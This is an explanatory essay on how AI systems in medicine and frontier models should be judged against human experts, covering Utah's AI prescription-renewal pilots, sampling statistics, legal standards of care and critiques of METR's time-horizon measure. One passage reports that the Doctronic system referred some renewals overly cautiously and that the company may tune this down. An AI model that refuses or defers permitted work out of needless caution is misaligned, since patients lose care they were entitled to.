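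A second physician reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of all cases. This figure could not be lower than the first physician's 91%, because the second physician didn't review the renewals that the first had accepted. If a second physician had objected to 5% of those, both would have approved about 86% of all renewals.

The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has begun an independent review. They also judged recommendations the system had already made, which may have made them more likely to agree. But a disagreement doesn't mean a patient would have been harmed. About three months into the pilot, the state knew of no serious safety incidents, and the disagreements reported to it carried at most "minor-to-moderate risk", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic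 AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

Doctronic had advertised a higher figure, saying that its system matched clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time. That figure is for treatment plans in a company study of 500 urgent-care consultations, where the system's first-choice diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81% of cases. The pilot's figures are better evidence about renewals because they come from actual renewals. Neither 91% nor 97% would meet the standard the state set for Legion.

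The published results don't include a human baseline, so it is hard to say whether 91% is good. Doctronic says in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contact with the patient. When the state considered whether the system should need access to patients' health records, its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) also weighed the benefits of access against the information that prescribers usually have when they renew a drug. If reviewers checked ordinary doctors' renewals in the same way, they might well ask for more information in over 9% of cases.

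### What a run of cases without errors can prove

Suppose a reviewer checks *n* cases and finds no errors. If the true error rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup> ≈ 3/n

| Cases checked without an error | Error rates ruled out |
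|---|---|
| 10 | Above 26% |
| 30 | Above 9.5% |
| 100 | Above 3% |
| 250 | Above 1.2% |
| 500 | Above 0.6% |
| 1,250 | Above 0.24% |

A new doctor whose first ten cases contain no errors could therefore still have an error rate of 26%. By itself, this review is much weaker evidence than 100 acne prescriptions without an error. Hospitals accept it because the doctor has already done years of supervised work. An AI system hasn't, so more of the evidence has to come from its early cases.

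The rule also assumes that the reviewer notices every error. The physician who reviewed primary care records with the Safer Dx questionnaire found 71% of known diagnostic errors. At that detection rate, finding no errors in 100 cases would rule out only true error rates above about 4.2%.

The pilots' targets allow some disagreements. Nolla's system could disagree with physicians on five of its first 100 prescriptions and still advance, although its true rate of disagreement could then be as high as 10%. Legion's first target allows four disagreements in 250 requests, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.6%. Its second allows nine in 1,000, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.6%.

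Nolla's requirement of zero serious adverse events is less strict than it sounds, because seeing none in 500 patients would still be compatible with a true rate of one in every 170. This may not matter much for acne creams, since there is good reason to expect them to cause serious harm far less often than that, but 500 patients would be too few for riskier drugs.

Doctronic's first 250 patients are spread over about 190 drugs, so many drugs may not come up. If 20 of the patients take a blood thinner, finding no errors among them rules out only error rates above 14% for blood thinners. Fortune instead reported 250 renewals in each category of medication. Finding no errors would then rule out rates above 1.2% in each category, which is an important difference for the riskier drugs.

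The sample is also weaker evidence about later patients if the system changes. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals now that physicians have found some referrals overly cautious. The tuned system would approve renewals for some patients whom the old one would have referred, and the cases already reviewed can't show how well it handles them. The state wrote in its data sheet that overcaution is welcome in a new system and that the office isn't rushing to reduce it, TechTarget reports.

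### Spot checks or constant supervision

The advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) objects that human review becomes occasional instead of continuous in pilots like Utah's. Price thinks health care already relies too much on continuous review. According to The Regulatory Review, he argues that most clinicians have neither the time nor the expertise to evaluate an AI system's recommendations. They also tend to trust automated advice even when other information contradicts it. The Kenyan trial gives his doubts some support, since experts judged that most of the clinicians' responses to the tool's alerts were unjustified.

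In the short term, Price wants hospitals to give clinicians limited, clearly defined roles in checking AI, with training and support. In the long term, he wants regulators to test how well systems work when clinicians supervise them only minimally, as might happen in a place with few doctors. Once a system is on the market, experts would check random samples of its work.

Random samples are good for estimating how often a system makes mistakes, and they take far less of physicians' time than reviewing every case. But they are slow to protect patients. Suppose a system issues 1,000 renewals a month, 0.5% of them are dangerous, and a physician reviews a random 10%. Each month's sample has only a 39% chance of containing a dangerous renewal. It would take six months for the chance of having sampled at least one to reach 95%, and by then about 30 patients would have received a dangerous renewal.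 A physician who checked every renewal before it was issued and caught only half of the dangerous ones would have protected 15 of these patients, but would have had to review 6,000 renewals instead of 600.

Price's proposal therefore seems best suited to treatments where a single mistake does little harm. Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, offers a way to combine the two approaches. In Stanford HAI's *Who's at Fault when AI Fails in Health Care?* (2024), she advises hospitals to monitor tools more intensively the riskier they are. They should judge risk by how likely a tool is to be wrong and how wrong it might be.

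The Doctronic contract doesn't apply this idea to individual drugs. Its list includes melatonin, a sleep aid, and flecainide, a heart drug that can cause dangerous heart rhythms. The system must refer complicated cases to a physician, but the planned rate of random checks is the same for both drugs. Physicians could instead keep approving every flecainide renewal and check very few melatonin renewals, without doing more work overall.

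Mello also advises hospitals to record exactly which version of a model they use, which would show them when earlier checks no longer apply. She returned to this problem in *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Although the pilot has meaningful safeguards, she warned of "scope creep", in which a company significantly changes a tool after its adoption without facing the same scrutiny again.

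Utah could also fill the gap in its own evidence by adding some renewals by ordinary doctors to the monthly samples, without telling reviewers which ones came from the AI system.

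## Whether AI and human experts should meet the same standard

Adding ordinary doctors' renewals to Utah's samples would show how the AI system compares with doctors, but not how good the system has to be. An obvious answer is "at least as good as a doctor". Some people want it to be better, and some philosophers argue that it may sometimes be worse. The debate often treats the standard as a single thing, although at least four things could be equal or unequal:

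| What could be equal | What equality would mean | A possible reason for inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy required | The AI system may make as many mistakes as the expert, but no more | One side is faster or cheaper, or its mistakes do more harm |
| Method of measurement | Both work on the same cases, with the same answer key and graders | The same test score can mean less for a machine than for a person |
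| Intensity of auditing | Reviewers check the same share of each side's work | One side has a much longer record |
| Consequences of a mistake | The same mistake leads to the same liability and the same response | A hospital can retrain one doctor, but a software fault affects every patient |

Someone can accept the same standard for AI and human experts in one row and reject it in another. For example, a hospital could require an AI system to find as many cancers as its radiologists do, and test both on the same scans, but check ten times as many of the system's readings as the radiologists' in the first year. The extra checks would make up for the system's lack of a track record, as physician approval of the first prescriptions does in Utah, without raising the accuracy required. If the system then missed a tumour because of a software fault, the hospital might withdraw it from every department,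 but would only retrain a radiologist who made the same mistake.

According to Owens (2026), in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, the FDA issued a discussion paper in August 2026 that considers assessing generative AI devices in much the same way as physicians. But passing an exam is weaker evidence of competence for a machine than for a medical graduate, so a regulator that wanted both to be equally accurate in practice would have to test the machine more thoroughly.

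### The case for equal standards

Philosophers have mostly discussed double standards in terms of transparency, meaning how well people can understand the reasons for a decision. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) worry that critics hold algorithms to an unrealistic standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. The paper reviews evidence that human decisions are often hard to explain too.

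Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* sets out the argument in two premises and rejects it. The first premise is that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to worry that AI should be more transparent. The second premise seems easier to doubt. Even if doctors and AI systems are equally hard to understand, making both easier to understand might benefit patients.

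Doctors and AI systems can also be opaque in different ways. Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019), point out that engineers can rerun a machine learning system and follow every step of its computation, but usually can't extract a short explanation from it. People explain themselves easily, but their explanations may be untrue, and nobody can trace a decision through a brain. The machine may therefore be more useful to an investigator trying to reproduce a wrong diagnosis, but a patient deciding whether to have surgery may learn more from the doctor.

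*We hold AI health advice to a standard we've never applied*, an essay about British health care, argues for equal standards of accuracy. It criticises warnings that chatbots are risky because they might make mistakes. Doctors get 10–15% of primary care diagnoses wrong, according to the essay, but hardly anyone warns patients to avoid doctors. One in seven people in the United Kingdom now ask a chatbot for health advice instead of seeing a general practitioner, a quarter of them because of waiting times. For that quarter, the essay compares the chatbot with having no access to a doctor.

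The human error rate in the essay is much higher than the 4.3% of consultations in which Cheraghi-Sohi and colleagues found a missed opportunity. But the argument works with either figure, because it needs only a rate well above zero. It is a good reply to people who reject chatbots merely because they can be wrong, but it can't show that chatbots are at least as accurate as doctors. Having no doctor is also the wrong comparison for some people. The essay reports that one in five people who used AI for health advice decided against seeing a professional because of what the chatbot told them. Some of them could probably have seen one, so the right comparison for them is with a doctor.

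### The case for a higher bar

One reason to demand more of AI is that a single system can repeat a mistake across a whole country. Suppose that 100,000 patients a year take a drug that is dangerous in combination with a common antibiotic, and that one doctor in 100 doesn't know this. About 1,000 patients will be at risk of a dangerous prescription. If one AI system treats all 100,000 and has a 1% chance of the same gap in its knowledge, the expected number is also 1,000, but either all the patients are at risk or none are.

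A health service might reasonably consider that small chance of disaster worse than a steady, smaller number of mistakes. But a fault that affects everyone is easier to notice, and developers can fix it everywhere at once, whereas the doctors who don't know about the interaction must each learn about it separately. Scale therefore seems a better argument for intensive auditing, especially after every update, than for a lower permitted error rate.

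AI systems can also fail in unfamiliar ways, which is a stronger reason to require greater accuracy from them. Froomkin and colleagues describe a neural network that predicted which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could send low-risk patients home. It was generally more accurate than models that experts had built by hand, but it rated patients with asthma as low-risk. In the data, these patients had done well because hospitals put them straight into intensive care. A doctor would be very unlikely to make this mistake, so hospital staff may not think to check for it.

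If colleagues catch a smaller share of an AI system's mistakes than of a human expert's, the system has to make fewer mistakes to be equally safe. Suppose doctors err in 5% of cases and colleagues catch 60% of those errors before they affect a patient, so that uncaught errors affect 2% of cases. If the same colleagues catch only 30% of the AI system's errors, its error rate can't exceed about 2.9% (0.02 / 0.7) without affecting more patients. An AI system whose mistakes were easier to spot than a doctor's could have a higher error rate and be equally safe.

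In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh argue for a double standard of transparency and specify two kinds of situations in which algorithms should meet a higher standard than people. The pneumonia case also gives their argument some support. The network looked good on overall accuracy, but someone still had to find out what it had learned before it could be safe to use.

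Weak accountability is another concern. A careless doctor can lose a licence or be sued, but a program can't, and Owens reports that questions about who is liable for an AI system's errors remain largely unaddressed. A company that expects no penalty has less reason to prevent mistakes. Deciding who is liable would address this directly, and the American Medical Association has called for clear accountability in its framework for AI liability. Requiring higher accuracy would be a poor substitute because it wouldn't compensate the patients who were still harmed.

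The law could also be harsher on AI companies than on doctors. As Froomkin and colleagues explain, a patient who sues a doctor must show that the doctor fell below a reasonable standard, while the maker of a defective product can be liable even if it was not careless. But it is unclear whether a diagnostic AI system is a product or a service, and whether an unexpected answer from it counts as a defect.

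### The case for a lower bar

Mainz, Munch and Bjerring (2023), in *Two Reasons for Subjecting Medical AI Systems to Lower Standards than Humans*, argue that it is sometimes right to give doctors' work to a less accurate AI system because it is faster or cheaper. They deliberately consider the hardest case for their argument, systems that diagnose deadly diseases without a doctor's involvement.

Mainz and colleagues compare an AI system with "the best, reasonably available human" who could otherwise have made the decision. The country's best diagnostician can't see every patient, so that person would be an unrealistic comparison. But comparing the system with any doctor who happened to be free could set too low a standard. In practice, the comparison would often be with whoever the system replaced.

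Comparing an AI system with the human expertise that is "reasonably available" is sensible when deciding how to treat a patient today, but less so when planning a health service, because what is available depends partly on what a government or hospital decides to pay for. A hospital that dismissed its specialists would lower the standard that the next AI system it bought had to meet. Even a system that is worse than a doctor can help patients who have none, but an authority that could afford to hire a doctor shouldn't use the comparison with having no doctor as a reason not to.

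#### An earlier but less accurate diagnosis

Mainz and colleagues say that speed can matter more than accuracy when a slow decision would be very harmful and unnecessary treatment is acceptable compared with late treatment or none. Their main example is sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection. They report that about 30% of patients with sepsis die and that every hour of delay in treatment raises the risk of death by about 8%. A system called Sepsis Watch can predict sepsis a median of five hours before doctors would normally recognise it.

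In their invented example, doctors and an AI system each assess 100 patients:

| | Doctors | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 80% |
| False alarms | 5 | 10 |
| Patients whose sepsis goes unnoticed, all of whom die | 5 | 10 |
| Patients diagnosed correctly who die because treatment came too late | 10 | 0 |
| Total deaths | 15 | 10 |

Mainz and colleagues describe all 100 patients as having sepsis, which would make false alarms impossible, but the example still works if only some of them have it. It also assumes that early treatment saves everyone. A more cautious example shows how large the AI system's head start has to be.

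Suppose that 1,000 patients have sepsis. Doctors recognise 90% of cases and the AI system 80%. Of the patients treated at the usual time, 30% die, and of those whose sepsis goes unnoticed, 60% die. Treating the patients *h* hours earlier than usual reduces their risk of death from 30% to 30% / 1.08<sup>h</sup>, which takes the 8% as a relative increase. The deaths are then:

| Who diagnoses | Deaths among recognised cases | Deaths among missed cases | Total |
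|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 270 | 60 | 330 |
| AI system, no head start | 240 | 120 | 360 |
| AI system, 1 hour earlier | 222 | 120 | 342 |
| AI system, 2 hours earlier | 206 | 120 | 326 |
| AI system, 5 hours earlier | 163 | 120 | 283 |

The AI system saves more patients than the doctors once its head start is longer than about 1.7 hours, so the principle seems right. Mainz and colleagues describe it as a lower standard for AI, but they judge both sides by the number of patients saved. The system can meet that standard with lower accuracy because accuracy doesn't measure how early a diagnosis comes.

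However, the example is a better argument for adding the AI system than for replacing the doctors. If the doctors still see the 200 patients the system missed and recognise sepsis in 90% of them at the usual time, total deaths fall from 283 to 229. The benefit would be smaller if doctors tended to miss the same patients as the system. A hospital that can afford both would probably do best to use both, and the system's misses would then matter less because doctors could still catch them.

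The second condition also needs more care than Mainz and colleagues give it. They say antibiotics and intravenous fluids are very safe for individual patients, although overuse of antibiotics can make bacteria resistant. But extra fluid can be dangerous for someone with heart failure, and staff who believe they are treating sepsis may stop looking for the real illness.

#### A cheaper diagnosis and its limits

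The argument from cost is that a cheaper system leaves money to help other patients. Mainz and colleagues cite a study estimating that AI screening for diabetic eye disease in Singapore could save about $15 million a year by 2050 without reducing accuracy. They also cite a review in which AI systems that read X-rays and scans of bones, joints and muscles did better than clinicians in 38% of studies and worse in 3.8%. Where the systems did worse, the average difference was about 5%. These examples don't show that health services have to accept lower accuracy to save money, but Mainz and colleagues need only claim that if a slightly less accurate system did save money, the savings would count in its favour.

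Mainz and colleagues set limits on their argument for accepting less accurate AI systems. Suppose a hospital uses a cheaper, slightly less accurate system to diagnose stomach cancer and spends the savings on better treatment for broken ankles. A few people might die of undetected cancer so that many others could recover a little better. An act utilitarian, who judges an action by the total welfare it produces, would accept this if the total rose, but many other philosophers would not, because they think no number of small benefits can justify a much greater harm to someone. Mainz and colleagues don't choose between these views. Their argument is least controversial when a health service accepts lower accuracy for a mild disease to detect or treat a more serious one.

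They also accept that patients may be entitled to some minimum accuracy, and that there is no general rule for how much accuracy a given saving is worth. Much depends on who gets the money. If a hospital's owners keep the savings as profit, patients get a less accurate diagnosis and nothing in return.

### The dispute over AI without doctors

Emanuel and Khosla's prediction raises the opposite problem, an AI system so accurate that involving a doctor makes care worse. They published their essay, written with Abe Baker-Butler and Neal Khosla, in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in August 2026. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that they expect AI to be ready to work alone in "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030.

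Some of their evidence comes from the AMIE and MAI-DxO studies. They also cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. A randomized trial from 2023 is closer to ordinary care because it involved real patients, though it tested a narrow task. Patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI system reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for patients whose physicians adjusted it.

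Emanuel and his co-authors argue that doctors can make AI worse, relying mainly on a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments. In those experiments, giving people AI improved their results when they did better than the AI, but when the AI did better than they did, the combination did worse than AI alone. Emanuel and his co-authors suggest that experts distrust algorithms even when they know the algorithms are more accurate, and that doctors lose skills as they rely on AI. They also point to chess, where computers alone had overtaken the best human-computer teams by 2017.

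A simple calculation shows why this could happen in medicine. Let *a* be the share of cases that the AI system gets right, *x* the share of its right answers that a doctor wrongly overrules, and *y* the share of its wrong answers that the doctor corrects. Their combined accuracy is

a(1 − x) + (1 − a)y

The doctor improves on the AI system only if y/x is greater than a/(1 − a). If the system is right 80% of the time, the doctor has to be more than four times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one. At 90% the doctor has to be more than nine times as likely, and at 98% more than 49 times. As AI improves, doctors who don't become much more selective about which answers they overrule will therefore reduce average accuracy.

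But average accuracy treats all mistakes alike. Suppose the system is right in 98% of 10,000 cases, and a doctor corrects half of its 200 mistakes but wrongly overrules 2% of its right answers. The doctor prevents 100 mistakes and adds 196, so accuracy falls to about 97%. If ten of the prevented mistakes would have killed someone and the new ones are mostly unnecessary blood tests, patients are still better off with the doctor. A hospital could get more of this benefit by letting doctors overrule the system only when they suspect serious harm.

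#### Financial interests and the reply from the AMA

Vinod Khosla and Neal Khosla, who co-wrote the essay, have a financial interest in the question. Medical Economics reports that Vinod Khosla has investments in OpenAI and Curai Health, and that Neal Khosla is Curai's chief executive. *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, a separate essay, also discloses Vinod Khosla's investment in a primary-care company that his son helped to found, where AI assistants work under doctors' supervision. These interests don't change the results of the studies, most of which other people ran, but they are a reason to check whether the essay selected and described those studies fairly. The AMA also has an interest, since it represents the doctors whom AI might replace.

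John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, criticised the use of simulations and said that some of the studies contradict the essay's conclusion, according to IT之家. The essay concedes part of this, acknowledging that most of the evidence comes from simulated cases and that a few recent studies found doctors as good as AI or better. Whyte also told Owens that performing a diagnostic test isn't the practice of medicine, and the AMA's new framework says that doctors remain responsible for human connection, clinical judgement and the proper use of technology.

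The objection about the evidence is more persuasive. Even if medicine involves much more than diagnosis, that doesn't mean a doctor should make the final diagnosis when AI is better at diagnosing. A clinic could let the AI system diagnose while doctors explain the result, examine patients and help them decide what they want.

The physician Robert Wachter accepts more of the essay than Whyte does. *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026) includes a reply by Emanuel and Baker-Butler that quotes him as agreeing that AI will often do better than doctors when someone supplies "a curated set of facts". He also expects AI to learn to pick out the important facts of a messy case by itself. But he thinks the essay undervalues the work doctors do besides diagnosing and choosing treatments, and that patients will continue to want that work.

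Wachter cited an Oxford study in which AI did much worse when laypeople described a case than when it received a written vignette. Emanuel and Baker-Butler object that the laypeople were describing someone else's illness, and might write "bad headache" where the case said it was the worst headache of the patient's life. The criticism is reasonable, although real patients can also leave out or play down important details.

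They prefer a study of 461 real visits, in which AI questioned the patients by chat and recommended treatment. Physicians then saw the same patients with the AI's recommendations available, and made worse recommendations than the AI had. This is better evidence than a vignette, because the AI gathered the facts itself. But the physicians may not have read the AI's recommendations. In NOHARM's randomized study, many physicians with an AI chat tool hardly used it. The 461 visits may therefore show mainly that AI alone did better than doctors alone, and be weaker evidence about doctors who weigh its advice carefully.

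### How the law sets the bar for doctors

Negligence law requires doctors to act as a reasonably competent doctor in their field would, which is known as the standard of care. A doctor who makes a wrong diagnosis is therefore not negligent if a competent colleague could reasonably have made the same one. Because the standard of care doesn't specify an error rate, developers can't use it as a numerical target for an AI system.

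Technology can change what counts as reasonable. Froomkin and colleagues describe a 1932 American case in which Judge Learned Hand found it negligent to send a tugboat to sea without a working radio for storm warnings, although carrying one wasn't yet a general custom. Courts long gave doctors more protection if they followed their profession's customs, but many American states have reduced that protection. In 1974 the Supreme Court of Washington required a cheap glaucoma test for a patient under 40, even though eye specialists didn't routinely give it at that age.

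A later opinion by Hand led to a formula for such cases. Skipping a precaution is negligent if its cost *B* is less than the probability *P* of the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the size *L* of that harm:

B < PL

Suppose an AI second reading costs $20 per scan and prevents a harm worth $500,000 in one scan out of 10,000. The expected benefit is $50 per scan, so a hospital that left it out would be negligent. If it prevented the harm in only one scan out of 50,000, the expected benefit would be $10 and the hospital could reasonably do without it.

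#### When superior AI would become the standard

Froomkin and colleagues predict that once AI is demonstrably better than doctors at some type of diagnosis, American malpractice law will require its use. Many hospitals could adopt it quickly by sending data to a remote system instead of buying expensive equipment. At first a doctor working with AI may do better than either alone, in which case the combination would be the standard of care. If AI alone became as good as the combination, using it alone would meet the standard, and a doctor who overruled it would run a serious legal risk.

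They think this could eventually harm patients. If AI made nearly all the decisions, new training data would consist mostly of the results of its own choices. A system that consistently chose a mediocre treatment might never get the data needed to show that another was better. They propose changing the standard of care to require meaningful review by a doctor as well as AI, but admit that this would be expensive and that some patients might not be able to afford the care.

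Courts can also adopt a technology too early. Froomkin and colleagues give the example of electronic monitoring of babies' heart rates during labour. Early studies suggested that it would halve deaths during labour and cases of cerebral palsy. Later studies undermined this prediction, but malpractice verdicts based on it continued.

Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, reaches a more cautious conclusion about English law. Under the Bolam test, from a 1957 case, a doctor isn't negligent for following a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts. The 1997 Bolitho case added that this opinion must have a logical basis. Berz argues that better average performance can't by itself create a duty to use AI. For such a duty to arise, regulators must have approved the system, an institution such as the National Institute for Health and Care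 Excellence (NICE) must have endorsed it, and doctors must have enough information about its data and limits to judge when to use it. Doctors who then declined to use it would need a reason other than unease about AI, for example that the patient refused or differed from those the system was designed for.

One of her reasons is that a system can beat the average doctor without beating the doctor in the case. Another is that an average can hide harm to a minority. Suppose doctors misdiagnose 10% of all patients, while an AI system misdiagnoses 5% of a majority group and 20% of a minority group:

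| | Doctors' mistakes | AI system's mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 900 majority patients | 90 | 45 |
| 100 minority patients | 10 | 20 |
| All 1,000 patients | 100 | 65 |

The AI system makes 35% fewer mistakes overall but twice as many among minority patients. A hospital that knew this could use the system only for majority patients until its developers fixed the problem. Berz adds that if a system is known to be less reliable for a patient's group, the doctor may have to tell the patient.

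Berz excludes generative AI, so her analysis doesn't directly cover chatbots, and she writes about a different legal system than Froomkin and colleagues do. But they also disagree about how much a system's average performance can prove. Froomkin and colleagues consider a system superior if it makes significantly fewer errors of one type, such as missed illnesses or false alarms, without making more of the other. Berz would also ask whether the doctor had good reason to trust the system for the particular patient.

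The sepsis system that Mainz and colleagues imagine makes more errors of both types than the doctors do, so it wouldn't count as superior under Froomkin and colleagues' definition. But if it prevented enough deaths at a low enough cost, a court that applied Hand's formula could still find a hospital negligent for not using it.

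## Human time and human work as yardsticks for frontier models

A court or hospital can compare an AI system with a judge or doctor on one type of decision. Frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time, do tasks ranging from looking up a fact to running experiments for days, and their scores on any one test soon approach 100%. Evaluators have therefore looked for yardsticks that cover many tasks. The best known is the time a skilled person would need to do the same work.

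### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Models usually finish much faster than people, so the horizon doesn't measure how long the model works.

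METR began with 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password, take a person a second or two. One of the longer ones, rewriting a financial program to run 30 times faster, takes about eight hours. METR had people do the tasks and recorded how long the successful attempts took. Each model then tried every task about eight times, and a program marked each attempt as a success or a failure.

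Finally, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve for each model:

P = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−β(log<sub>2</sub> h − log<sub>2</sub> t)</sup>)

*P* is the model's chance of success on a task that takes people time *t*, *h* is the model's horizon, and β measures how quickly *P* falls each time the task length doubles. The formula is nearly the item response formula that exam boards use, with human time in place of difficulty.

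METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average β of roughly 0.6. For a model with a horizon of ten hours, the formula then predicts:

| Human time for the task | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | 80% |
| 5 hours | 65% |
| 10 hours | 50% |
| 20 hours | 35% |
| 40 hours | 23% |

For the two-hour task, log<sub>2</sub> 10 − log<sub>2</sub> 2 is 2.32. Multiplying by 0.6 gives 1.39, and 1 / (1 + e<sup>−1.39</sup>) is 80%.

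Time horizons are averages over many tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Some work requires 98% reliability. Extending the formula to that level reduces a ten-hour horizon to seven minutes, so an employer can't necessarily give the model ten-hour jobs. The seven-minute figure is itself a guess, because the curve is poorly tested at the extremes. One of the 2025 paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026), estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very varied tasks at each length.

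### The human testers

Contractors did most of the longer tasks. They had about five years' relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR employees did the tasks that take less than a minute.

Of the testers' 558 attempts at the longer tasks, 286 succeeded. METR left the rest out of its task times on the grounds that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. But if someone gives up after six hours, that is still some evidence that the task takes more than six hours. Leaving such attempts out makes tasks look shorter and therefore lowers the models' horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that including them would raise horizons by 28–47%.

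Because METR's testers also failed some tasks, a model that succeeds half the time on a long task may be no less reliable than they were. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* therefore proposes a different measure, the longest task on which a model is more reliable than people. By this measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% measure over the same period.

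The result is fragile, though the idea is appealing. The new horizon is the point where the model's curve crosses the human one. If both fall at nearly the same rate, a tiny change in either can move the crossing from hours to centuries. The title of a later forum post, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, illustrates the problem. In the comments, a defender of the measure said that the main point wasn't that the existing human data were good enough for an accurate prediction.

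Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimate that only about four people typically attempted each task. METR combines the times of successful attempts with the geometric mean, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than an ordinary average does. If two people take two hours and eight hours, the geometric mean is four hours and the ordinary average is five, which is 25% longer. Ordinary averages would also be about 25% longer in METR's data.

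Some tasks have no measured human time. In the 2025 paper, researchers estimated the times for 21 of 169 tasks, partly from how long similar tasks had taken. In the later set of 228 tasks, 29% had no usable measurement, according to Nguyen and Fithian. Most of the missing measurements are for long tasks, which matter most for current models.

### What faster people would change

Kwa and colleagues also tested how much the choice of people matters, using a small set of problems from METR's own software. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the maintainers, who work on that code every day. The models did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would.

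If everyone METR timed had been five times faster, every task would count as a fifth as long and every horizon would shrink to a fifth. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of November 2026, report that horizons now double about every 3.6 months. A fivefold change is 2.32 doublings, or about eight months of progress:

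| People used as the yardstick | A 10-hour horizon becomes | Equivalent months of progress |
|---|---|---|
| METR's contractors | 10 hours | 0 |
| People 5 times faster | 2 hours | 8 |
| People 18 times faster | 33 minutes | 15 |

The rate of growth stays the same, because dividing every horizon by five leaves the ratios between them unchanged.

METR advises readers to think of its two-hour tasks as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer, not for someone who already knows the project. That is a sensible comparison for a company deciding whether to hire a contractor or use an AI agent. But METR's horizon is much too long for an experienced programmer deciding whether to delegate a repair in familiar code. Eight months is a short time in most debates about the future of AI, but a company that bought a system because of its ten-hour horizon could be badly disappointed.

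### Whether the growth rate survives criticism

The writer Nathan Witkin thinks the graph of rising horizons can't be saved. In *Against the METR graph*, he objects that METR recruited its testers mainly through its employees' professional networks and generalised from them to "humans". He also objects that testers earned $50–100 an hour plus bonuses, so they could earn more by working slowly.

The bonuses reduce this problem but probably don't remove it. Testers who succeeded got a bonus of half the hourly rate times the average time on the task, and the fastest got another bonus of the full rate times that average. For a tester who earns $80 an hour on a task that averages four hours, finishing an hour sooner costs $80 in pay, while the speed bonus is worth $320. Hurrying therefore pays only if it raises the chance of winning the speed bonus by more than 25 percentage points. However, a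 tester who could spend the saved hour on another paid task would lose nothing by finishing early.

METR accepts much of the criticism about individual horizons. In a January 2026 note, it acknowledges that top engineers would be faster and that the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, measured at 4 hours 49 minutes, could as easily be 3.5 hours as 6.5. METR's main defence is that the growth rate doesn't depend much on such errors.

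Witkin replies that this holds only if the errors are the same size for short and long tasks. An expert can't be much faster than a contractor at a ten-second task, but might be far faster at a ten-hour one. METR answers that its longest tasks are about 10,000 times as long as its shortest, so even an error that grows with length would hardly change the doubling time.

A rough calculation can check both arguments. A factor of 10,000 is 13.3 doublings. If the testers were as fast as experts on the shortest tasks but five times slower on the longest, the real range would be a factor of 2,000, or 11 doublings. The seven-month doubling time that Kwa and colleagues found for 2019–2025 would become about 8.5 months, which is noticeably slower, but horizons would still be growing exponentially.

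Estimates of recent growth are less certain because they cover a much smaller range. The best model's horizon rose from 59 minutes in March 2025 to about 27 hours in November 2026, which is nearly five doublings. If the testers were as fast as experts on one-hour tasks but five times slower on day-long ones, only about two and a half of those doublings would remain after correction, and horizons would have grown about half as fast. METR's note mentions a similar concern raised by a colleague, Tom Cunningham. Most of the longer tasks had no measured human times, so a consistent error in the estimates could have led METR to misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025.

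Witkin also notes that METR treats the human times as exact when it calculates its published margins of error, and he expects the true uncertainty to be enormous. ErnestScribbler tested this by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through the calculation. The margins around the horizons widened by only 14%, and the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between testers would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. So randomness isn't the main problem, although reanalyzing the same times can't show how a different group of people would have done. ErnestScribbler also couldn't test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger testers. If it did, long tasks would look too short, and real growth would be faster than the graph shows.

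Nguyen and Fithian raise the separate problem that human time isn't always a good guide to how hard a task is for an AI. Using 228 tasks and 26 models, they estimated how hard each task was for the models and compared this with how long it took people. Among tasks that took people between 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any harder for the models. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, the relationship is close to what METR assumed, and they don't dispute the exponential growth.

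#### How far the tasks resemble real work

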